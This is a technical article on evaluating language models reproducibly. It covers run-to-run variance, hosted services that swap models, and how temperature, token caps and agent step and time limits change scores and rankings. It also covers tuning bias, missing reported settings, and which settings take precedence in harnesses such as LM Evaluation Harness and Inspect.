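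Potatmitis and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a laboratory that ran each model once would have ranked them in reverse about one time in eight. If the differences between runs are normally distributed, averaging five runs of each model on the same questions would reduce that risk to about 0.4%.

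Potatmitis and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a model on three benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and found that scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. They conclude that sampling alone does not explain the variation. Some of it may come from the prompting methods, which can include random steps of their own.

Guo and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about single runs. They ran four open-weight models three times each at temperature 0 and measured these accuracies on the harder list-reordering problems.

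| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.8% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25.9% | 28.0% | 29.5% |

All four models scored lowest in the first run and highest in the third. If the order were random, they would all share the same order only one time in 216. Guo and colleagues attribute the variation to GPU kernels and other conditions that affect many questions at once. The steady rise suggests that something in the set-up also changed between runs. If a laboratory had tested one model in the first run and another in the third, that change could have added about 3 points to the second model's score.

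### When the host changes the model

An evaluator who uses a hosted service also relies on the host to run the model it names. Dai and Fan tested whether a reseller did this for the Claude, GPT and Grok models it offered. They asked each model to count sequences of 210 different lengths and compared the answers, including the mistakes, with their earlier results for the real models.

All eight Claude names tested through one reseller gave nearly identical answers, with capacities of 460 to 480, while the real models' capacities ranged from 92 to 622. The GPT and Grok names all had capacities of 44 to 46, while the real models had 94 to 226. The operator later confirmed that it served all the Claude names with one Opus-class model and the others with a small OpenAI model. A benchmark run through this reseller would have listed the same model under several names and reported differences between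 them.

This was an extreme case, but honest hosts of the same open weights can also produce different results, because each chooses its own inference engine, number format, chat template and output limit. Two hosts using the engines Pape and colleagues compared, with their default settings, could score more than 16 points apart on GSM8K, and an outside evaluator could not see the server logs that might explain the gap.

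A host can even prevent a test from running. Dai and Fan had to leave out two open-weight models, Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, because the host returned an error whenever the models were instructed to answer with only a number. An evaluator who counted those errors as wrong answers would have scored both models at 0%.

If a model's weights are open, an evaluator can check a host by running the model privately and comparing the scores. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each GPQA question correctly, and the evaluator samples 16 responses per question from each source at the same temperature. Sampling alone would give the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so a gap of 4 points would be strong evidence that the host is running the model differently.

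### What evaluators can still do

Repeated runs are the most useful substitute for fixed settings. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least nine runs for their purposes. With 30 runs, the typical 95% confidence interval was less than two percentage points wide. Alternating between models, instead of finishing one before starting the next, also helps prevent a change in the service from favouring one of them.

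The evaluator should record the exact model identifier, the date of the run and how the requests reached the model, including any intermediary service. Guo and colleagues used identifiers that contain a date, such as o3-2025-04-16. Anthropic's newer identifiers have no date but still refer to a fixed version. A name such as gpt-5-chat-latest does not identify a fixed version, so the date of the run is especially important.

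Finish reasons and token counts can show whether a hidden output limit cut a response short. If a response is empty, has the finish reason "length" and used nearly all its tokens on reasoning, the model ran out of tokens before it could answer. Dai and Fan gave results limited by the token cap a separate label and left them out of their conclusions about counting. They also raised the cap fourfold for 16 reasoning configurations that had reached it. Counting capacity rose by a median of about a dozen items, but ten of the 16 still ran out of tokens.

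Dai and Fan also labeled every model in their data that lacked temperature control. They kept these models in the main results because leaving them out would have removed many of the frontier models. Other researchers can use the labels to repeat the analysis without these models and see whether the conclusions change.

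## Identical settings or each model's best settings

A fair comparison between two models can mean running both with identical settings, giving each the settings that suit it best, or letting both use the same amount of compute. These rules measure different things, so the choice of rule can change which model wins.

| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identical settings | Which model does better under these exact conditions? |
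| Recommended or tuned settings | Which model does better when its user sets it up well? |
| Equal cost | Which model does better for a given number of tokens, amount of money or length of time? |

### The case for each rule

Using identical settings for every model gives an evaluator the least room to favour one of them, and a second laboratory has only one configuration to copy. This approach works especially well for comparing versions of the same model, such as before and after further training, because the effect of a change in settings could easily hide a small gain or be mistaken for one.

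However, the same temperature can affect models differently, because temperature divides the logits and some models space their logits more widely than others. In the example from Natalia's problem, logits of 3, 2 and 1 gave the correct token a probability of 66.5% at a temperature of 1. A model with logits of 6, 4 and 2 for the same tokens would give it 86.7%, which the first model reaches only at a temperature of 0.5. Some closed models also have a fixed temperature, so the evaluator may be unable to use the same value for every model.

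The argument for using recommended settings is that people normally use them. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) treats the values that a model's creator supplies as optimal and notes that greedy decoding is commonly discouraged. If a reasoning model loops at temperature 0, its greedy score measures performance in a configuration that the model's developer tells users to avoid.

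Comparing models at equal cost matters to anyone paying for the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as agents, which work through a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. On a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A buyer with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer o4-mini.

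*HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, gives a more recent example. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 tasks for $136, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354. Sonnet cost $3.58 per completed task and Opus cost $8.23, so the five additional tasks cost about $44 each. Whether Opus is worth the extra money depends on the value of a completed task, which no benchmark can measure.

Comparing models by dollars instead of tokens can also change the result. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so equal token budgets would have cost nearly 190 times as much for Opus. Kapoor and colleagues looked for the agents that no competitor beat on both accuracy and resource use. Opus 4.1 was among them on three of eight benchmarks when they measured use in tokens, but on only one when they measured it in dollars.

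*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that token counts are not comparable across models or providers and recommends reporting dollars per verified success. Dollars are easier to compare, but a provider can change its prices without changing the model.

### Published scores under different settings

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the settings that developers of open reasoning models used for their published AIME 2024 scores. Some of these settings are listed below.

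| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Cap (tokens) | Responses per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| s1.1-32B | 0 | – | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

A paper that compares its new score with another model's published score is often comparing settings as well as models. The number of responses can also be misleading. For example, the 64 responses for s1.1-32B used greedy decoding, so they should differ only through rounding and are little evidence of how the model performs with sampling.

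Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much the settings matter by running nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, a 40-question mathematics contest. They changed one setting at a time and averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH500. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 moved scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p over the same range moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Lower output caps reduced accuracy by amounts that depended on the model and benchmark.

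Some of this variation is noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest of eleven averages, each taken over ten runs, would differ by about 5 points by chance alone. The largest temperature effect is well above 5 points, but part of the top-p effect may be chance.

They also reran identical configurations on five computing clusters, and AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Leaving out the chat template lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. Switching the evaluation harness from LightEval to Evalchemy left one model at 26.6% and lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%, though with only three runs that drop could be due to chance.

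Scores also varied widely between runs at fixed settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points over 20 runs. With 30 questions and independent responses, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with one harness, the same type of rented GPU and the best settings they found for each method. The models below are all versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Each figure is the average of ten runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

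| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, the models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks, and note that many of the other gains fall within the starting model's run-to-run variation.

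That yardstick suits a score from a single run, but it is too strict for an average of ten runs, whose standard error is smaller by a factor of √10. STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 has a standard error of 2.3 points, so random draws alone are unlikely to explain it. The stronger reason to doubt STILL-3 is that its gain shrank to 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6, on the new problems in AIME 2025.

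Other gains held up. OpenThinker-7B, trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model. On AIME 2025, the scores were 26.0% and 7.3%. Differences this large are much harder to produce by adjusting temperature or repeating runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. For small benchmarks such as AIME, they recommend at least ten runs with different random seeds.

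### The cost of tuning on the test

Tuning can raise a reported score even when it doesn't improve the model's performance. Suppose eleven temperatures are equally good and scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator who runs each temperature once and reports the highest score will overstate the model's performance by 7.9 points on average, because the highest score comes from a lucky run. The table shows the expected overstatement for other numbers of settings.

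| Settings tried | One run per setting | Ten runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 11 | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |

Using ten runs per setting reduces the bias, but whoever tries more settings still has an advantage. A developer who tests 100 combinations for a new model and two for a rival would gain about 3 points this way. People naturally spend more effort on their own model, so this can happen without any intent to cheat.

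Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds removes the lucky draws, but the setting may still happen to suit these 30 problems and do worse on another 30. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise fixing the settings across tasks, which limits this bias because an evaluator can't pick a different temperature for every benchmark. But they ran their sweeps on the benchmark questions, and their recommendations don't mention separate questions for tuning.

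*BCT* (2026), a paper on sampling from a different kind of language model, shows how to keep tuning separate from testing. The researchers chose a value for one sampling setting before testing on GSM8K, using 768 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They first removed problems that also appeared in the training data or lacked a reliable answer. None of the remaining 634 matched a GSM8K test question. They tried five values on these problems, then ran GSM8K with the best value for each model, 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. AIME evaluators could similarly tune on an earlier year's contest and test on the latest.

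An evaluator can also avoid tuning by using settings published before the test. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) takes nearly all its sampling settings from each model's published configuration, including whether to sample at all. The few exceptions, such as a repetition penalty of 1.3 for Google's Gemma models, address known faults.

Using the developer's published settings prevents the evaluator from choosing a favourable temperature, but the developer may already have chosen one by testing on AIME. The score would still describe what users get when they follow the developer's advice, though the model may do worse on questions the developer never tried. To compare laboratories, it is fairer to tune every model on the same separate questions, with the same number of attempts. This takes more computation, so there is good reason to use published settings when the gap between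 models is large.

### When one cap does not suit every model

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* used different sampling settings for each model but the same cap of 32,768 tokens for all. A shared cap works only if every model can handle responses of that length. In their retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues gave most models 32,768 tokens but capped the Qwen2.5-Math models at 4,096 because of their shorter context windows. A shared cap of 4,096 would have stopped many reasoning models before they reached an answer.

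Any low cap also favours concise models. For example, a 1,024-token cap cut the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning far below that of plain Phi-4. Training can produce the same advantage. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3 models, one of which encourages shorter reasoning. The concise versions mostly matched or beat the others at low caps, and the gap tended to shrink as the cap rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. On one contest, HMMT 2026, the concise versions stayed ahead at every cap, so finishing within the cap does not fully explain their advantage there.

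Researchers can also describe budgets as matched when they differ. Zeng and colleagues report that small models trained for concise reasoning beat Gemini 3.1 Pro "under matched reasoning-length budgets". One of them, a version of Qwen3-4B, averaged 61.0% on four mathematics benchmarks with a cap of 8,192 tokens. Gemini averaged 54.4% with 2,048 tokens and 88.0% with 8,192. On AIME, the Qwen model's responses averaged 2,253 tokens, more than Gemini's smaller budget allowed. The result shows that the small model reasons concisely, but not that it would beat Gemini under the same cap.

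*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) used a compromise between identical and model-specific settings. It tested eight open-weight models on simple text operations, such as counting letters or recognising palindromes. Every model used greedy decoding with no stop strings. Models in the same mode had the same output limit, 2,048 tokens without thinking and 8,192 with it, so thinking models had room to reason.

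The two caps make it harder to say what causes a difference between modes. Larni and colleagues acknowledge that the modes they compare also differ in response length and chat template, and they treat thinking as a setting that users can turn on or off. On palindromes, with four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. Truncation probably did not cause the drop, because all of the model's thinking responses in the four-example tests contained a valid answer. Greedy decoding may have contributed, since Qwen advised against it for thinking mode in the earlier Qwen3 models.

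### Scores plotted against a budget

Instead of choosing one cap, an evaluator can report the score at every cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define such a curve as:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, s_i is the final mark for attempt i, and κ_i is the number of tokens the model had used when it first earned that mark. The last term is 1 if κ_i is at most t and 0 otherwise. The curve therefore shows the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count, and one set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve.

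In an invented example, two models answer 100 questions. Model A writes short solutions, and Model B reasons at length. The table shows how many correct answers each model completes within each output limit.

| Cap (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 55 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 55 |
| 8,000 | 62 | 75 |
| 16,000 | 62 | 80 |

Model A leads by 30 points when output is capped at 2,000 tokens, but model B leads by 18 when the cap is 16,000. If scores rise linearly between the measured caps, B overtakes A at about 5,100 tokens. A leaderboard that used only one of these caps would give a ranking that is correct for that cap but misleading for the other.

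Now suppose B's tokens cost half as much as A's. For the price of 4,000 tokens from A, a user gets 8,000 from B, and B leads by 75 correct answers to 60. The models tie at 55 correct answers each when A has 2,000 tokens and B has 4,000. When the budget is measured in money instead of tokens, A's token budget at the crossing point falls by more than half.

Even with a shared cap of 8,000 tokens, A might use 1,500 on average and B 5,000. A curve that compares models at equal token use should therefore show the average number of tokens used on the horizontal axis, including those used in failed attempts.

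### Rankings that change with the cap

The ranking of real models also changes with the output cap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models with greedy decoding at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. These are the leading models at four of the caps, with the runners-up in brackets.

| Cap | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
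|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% (GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6%) | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% (Llama 3 8B, 13.5%) | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% (Llama 3.3 70B, 4.5%) |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% (Llama 3.3 70B, 76.6%) | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% (GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0%) | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% (Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6%) |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% (Qwen3 32B, 80.2%) | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% (GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2%) | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% (GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8%) |
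| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% (Qwen3 32B, 91.7%) | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% (Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1%) | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% (Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0%) |

The clearest reversal is on GSM8K, where the leads at 256 and 4,096 tokens are both far larger than chance would produce. The final leads on MATH-500 and GPQA are not statistically significant. On GPQA, the smallest model led at 512 tokens with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Its lead probably reflects how often it finished its answers within the limit rather than its ability in science.

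Even 4,096 tokens was too few for Qwen3 32B, which reached that cap on 59.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the MATH-500 questions that all four models finished, Qwen led with 86.7%. Those questions are probably easier than average, so the figure doesn't show that Qwen would lead on the whole benchmark with more tokens. Testing that would require raising the cap until Qwen's score levelled off.

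Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran every cap separately, which added noise to their curves. On 19.1% of GPQA questions, Llama 3 8B completed a correct answer at one cap but gave a wrong answer at a higher one. Rounding differences are a more likely explanation than overthinking, to which they attribute the change, because raising the cap should not alter a greedy response that has already finished.

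The cap used in training can also determine the test cap at which two models switch rank. *Budget Internalization* compared checkpoints trained with caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, then tested them on AIME at several caps.

| Training cap | Test at 2k | Test at 4k | Test at 8k | Test at 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 17.2% | 35.9% | 44.3% | 47.6% |
| 8k | 1.3% | 24.3% | 50.2% | 53.7% |

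Each checkpoint led at the cap used in its training. A laboratory that trains and tests with the same cap would therefore see an advantage that might disappear with a different cap.

### How far the curve should extend

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much performance models lose under typical token budgets. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The token totals include everything the model read and wrote. The table shows the average gain beyond the upper end of the typical budget.

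| Benchmark | Typical budget | Extended budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

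Longer reasoning explains only part of the gains on Humanity's Last Exam, because models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and any correct submission earned full credit. In the half of attempts where the model was also told whether each answer was right, the average gain was 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 in the other half. A user who needs one answer and can't check it would benefit less from the extra tokens. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

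Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off sooner. Testing at a single low budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. A curve drawn by cutting long runs short can't show a drop in accuracy, because S(t) never falls, so the evaluator has to run the model separately at each effort level.

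### Step limits for agents

An agent benchmark may limit steps (usually turns or tool calls), total tokens or elapsed time, and any of these limits can end a task before the agent finishes. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, found that raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls improved success rates, while raising it to 15 added little. Far fewer attempts ran out of tool calls at 10 than at 5, so the lower limit had been cutting off agents that could have succeeded.

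The effect was larger on *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents work with three-dimensional scenes. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 150 lifted overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and the agents' ranking changed as the limit rose. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, but changes on tasks with jointed objects ranged from −3.0 to +6.1 points. The same step limit can therefore severely restrict one kind of task and hardly affect another.

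Agents given the same number of steps can do different amounts of work, because one may use a step to run a short command while another writes and tests a whole program. *OfficeTown* (2026), which reports agent scores at five turn limits, warns that turn counts are not directly comparable as a measure of computation.

The two studies also drew their curves differently. *SceneActBench* scored the agent's unfinished work at each limit, while *OfficeTown* scored an attempt as zero until the turn it ended. An agent that completes its work on turn 30 and then checks it for 20 more turns would earn credit at turn 30 under the first method and at turn 50 under the second. Neither method shows what the agent would have done if it had known the limit and hurried.

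### Token limits for agents

A limit on total tokens allows for long and short steps, but reaching it doesn't necessarily mean the limit was too low. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but substantially larger budgets barely improved its success rate. An agent, like a response stuck in a loop, can use up any budget without getting closer to an answer.

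The success rate at several budgets is more informative than the share of tasks that reached one limit. If success is still rising at the highest budget, the evaluation has measured only what the agent can do within that budget.

### Time limits and the speed of the set-up

Time limits test speed as well as ability. *TML-Bench* (2026), in which agents build predictive models from tables of data, runs every task with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The paper distinguishes the ability to produce a quick first version from the ability to improve it over several rounds. The harness records a timeout if an agent exceeds the limit, even if the agent has already saved a usable answer.

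*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a time limit can change scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents complete tasks through a command line. Over half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the agent software, which gives the model its tools and manages its steps.

They then ran the same OpenAI models with two such programs, OpenAI's Codex and Terminal-Bench's own Terminus-2. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. When the limit was extended up to 32 times, that gap closed and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5, so most of Codex's advantage came from its speed.

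These gaps are too large to dismiss as ordinary noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores on a software engineering benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Buchanan and colleagues call any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point" and recommend testing how sensitive the results are to the budget.

Speed is sometimes part of the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives the example of a countdown link that disappears before a slow agent can click it. For such tasks, the paper recommends plotting success against the deadline and stating the hardware used. On a task without a natural deadline, a strict time limit can lower a model's score just because its server is slow. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because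 traffic changed, although the company did not measure this effect.

Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processor limits by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. Beyond that, they let the agent use methods that were impossible with less.

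In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some language models first install a large set of data science software, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. Tight limits therefore favour the second approach, while generous limits allow both. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators document and match the resources.

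Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits using Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with ample resources first and then choose limits that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It sometimes timed out or exceeded its limit on output tokens, and the developers had not turned on a setting that would have raised that limit to 128,000. With the same time limit as Claude Opus 5, it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, 3.3 times the 6.5 billion that Opus used.

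## What evaluators report and what another laboratory needs

A second laboratory can repeat an evaluation only if it knows the settings, and most published results leave some of them out. The evaluation harness or inference engine then uses a default for each missing setting, so two laboratories can follow the same description and still run different tests.

### How often papers identify their software

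Besides comparing inference engines, Pape and colleagues surveyed how often researchers name the engine they used. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five major machine learning and language conferences from 2023 to 2025. They narrowed the list with a keyword search, then used a language model to read the remaining papers in full and select the 9,018 in which researchers had run open-weight models to generate text.

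The language model then searched each of these papers for the name of an engine and a link to the authors' code. If the link led to GitHub, a program checked for a file listing the software the code depends on, such as requirements.txt or a Dockerfile.

| What the paper provided | Papers | Share of the 9,018 |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub with a dependency file | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| Code on GitHub without a dependency file | 1,778 | 19.7% |
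| A GitHub link with no code behind it | 460 | 5.1% |
| A link to another site, which the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7.4% |
| No link, but the text names an engine | 820 | 9.1% |
| No link and no engine named | 1,437 | 15.9% |

Of the 2,257 papers without a link, 36% named an engine. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories, 63% had a dependency file. The survey doesn't report how often papers with working code also named the engine in the text, so it gives no overall rate.

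A dependency file may not help much either. It can list a package without fixing the version, and the survey accepted general files such as a Makefile. Even a file that fixes the version of vLLM doesn't show the temperature or the output cap.

The counts are approximate. Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage and agreed with the language model on 88% of decisions about relevance, 96% about code and 94% about engines. They describe all 9,018 papers as running models locally, but they also allowed the language model to include papers that used open-weight models through a hosted service. Such a paper counted as naming an engine if it named the host, even though its authors may not have known what software the host ran.

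### Missing temperatures and output caps

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined results from leaderboards, harness logs and community contributions in one database and checked them for generation settings. The output cap was missing from 95.6% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature from 93.9%.

These figures describe the database, which can omit details given in the original publication. But a setting reported in a paper's appendix is little use to someone comparing hundreds of scores on a leaderboard.

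Unreported settings matter most when published scores disagree. In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Chance explains some of these differences, because the study used the same threshold for a 30-question contest as for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Readers can't tell which ones without knowing the settings.

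### Which setting wins

An LM Evaluation Harness task file has a field for the temperature, output cap and stop strings. According to the harness's reference, this field is empty by default. The GSM8K example in the harness's *Your First Task* turns sampling off and stops at the first blank line but sets no cap, so the cap must come from elsewhere in the harness or from the engine. The blank-line rule would cut off the output of any model that leaves a blank line between the steps of its solution.

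Generation settings supplied at the start of a run override those in the task file, according to LM Evaluation Harness' *evaluation config*. Task authors should raise the file's version number after any breaking change, but an override at run time changes neither the file nor its number. Two results for the same task version can therefore come from runs with different output limits.

Other defaults can matter as much. LM Evaluation Harness's *Configuration Files* lists the chat template as off by default, and leaving it off can lower the scores of models trained to follow instructions. The harness also discards the model's responses unless the evaluator sets it to save them.

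Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, has more layers of settings. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* lists them from lowest to highest priority: the task definition, changes made in code, a settings file called .env, environment variables and the command line. If the evaluator runs an open-weight model on vLLM, the generation file supplied with the model adds another layer with lower priority than all of these.

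Suppose an evaluator uses Inspect and vLLM with these settings:

| Layer, from lowest priority to highest | Temperature | Output cap | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's generation file | 0.6 | – | 1.05 |
| Task definition | 0.5 | 2,048 | – |
| .env file | 0 | – | – |
| Command line | – | 4,096 | – |
| **Value used** | **0** | **4,096** | **1.05** |

The run combines values from three places. A second laboratory that copied the task and the command, but not the .env file, would sample at a temperature of 0.5. If it also used an engine that ignores the model's generation file, it would lose the repetition penalty.

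The .env file is easy to overlook because Inspect also searches parent folders for one. A temperature set there can override one typed on the command line. Some task authors define their own temperature option, which users set with "-T temperature=1.0", but this changes only the task definition, so a temperature in the .env file overrides it. The built-in option, "--temperature 1.0", overrides both.

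The cap that applies can also differ from the one the evaluator requested. vLLM crashed in the harness Evalchemy when the requested cap didn't fit in the model's context window. In *Fix vLLM crash when max_gen_toks exceeds model context window*, Ali-Elganzory (2026) proposed lowering the cap automatically. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a prompt of 300, a requested cap of 32,768 would become 3,796. The cap would vary between questions because longer prompts leave less room.

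An evaluation run can also have two conflicting length limits. In *changing max new tokens to None due to continuing warning on backend*, meg-huggingface quotes a warning from a run with limits of both 2,048 and 302 tokens, only one of which could take effect. An evaluator who reported the wrong limit would misstate it by a factor of nearly seven.

### A complete run record

The table below records a test of an invented reasoning model, Example-8B, on GSM8K. For each group, the last column shows what another laboratory may be unable to reproduce if the evaluator leaves that group out: the text, the verdict on each question, or the average score within a stated error.

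| Group | Entry | What can fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and questions | Example-8B, revision 3f9a1c7, with the tokenizer from the same revision; GSM8K test set, revision e53f04b, all 1,319 questions in the original order | Text, verdicts and average |
| Prompt | The model's chat template, saved in full, with its date fixed at 1 September 2026; no worked examples; an instruction to finish with "The answer is" and a number | Text, verdicts and average |
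| Decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, repetition penalty 1.0; seeds 1 to 4 | Text, verdicts and average; only text and verdicts if just the seeds are missing |
| Output cap | 16,384 requested; context window 32,768 and longest prompt 412, so 16,384 applied to every question | Text, verdicts and average |
| Stopping | No stop strings; end-of-sequence tokens 2 and 107; no minimum length | Text, verdicts and average |
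| Engine and hardware | vLLM 0.13.0, with the software container saved; BF16; FlashAttention; prefix caching off; one 80 GB H100 | Text and some verdicts; the average too if another engine has different defaults |
| Batch policy | Up to 64 requests at once; batch-invariant mode on | Text and a few verdicts |
| Scoring | Extractor version 2, which takes the number after "The answer is"; truncated responses count as wrong, whatever they contain | Verdicts and average |
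| Runs and error | Four responses per question; pass@1 of 91.4%; standard error of 0.2 points for repeated runs and 0.7 points including the choice of questions | Average, because there is no stated error to compare against |
| How responses ended | 5,276 responses, of which 53 (1.0%) reached the cap; mean length 1,700 tokens, median 1,240, 95th percentile 4,900 | None, but a mismatch is harder to explain |
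| Outputs | Text, token IDs, finish reason and mark for every response | Text and verdicts, because there is nothing to compare with |

The record needs both standard errors because they have different uses. If a second laboratory repeats the test on the same questions, the two averages should be within about 0.6 points of each other 95% of the time. A laboratory that used the larger, 0.7-point error for this comparison would accept a gap of up to 1.9 points and could miss a real fault. The 0.7-point error is for predicting how the model would do on new questions of the same kind.

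The truncation rate and output lengths help a second laboratory find out why its repeat of a run failed, although they don't help it carry out the repeat. If it scored 85%, with 8% of its responses reaching the cap, it could check the cap and look for repetition loops. If its truncation rate and output lengths matched the original, the scoring code would be a more likely cause.

Evaluators should fill in the reporting form from saved requests and server logs rather than from the settings they meant to use, because a complete form can still contain wrong values. The LexiCon paper, for example, listed a temperature of 0.2 for GPT-5, which probably accepts only 1.

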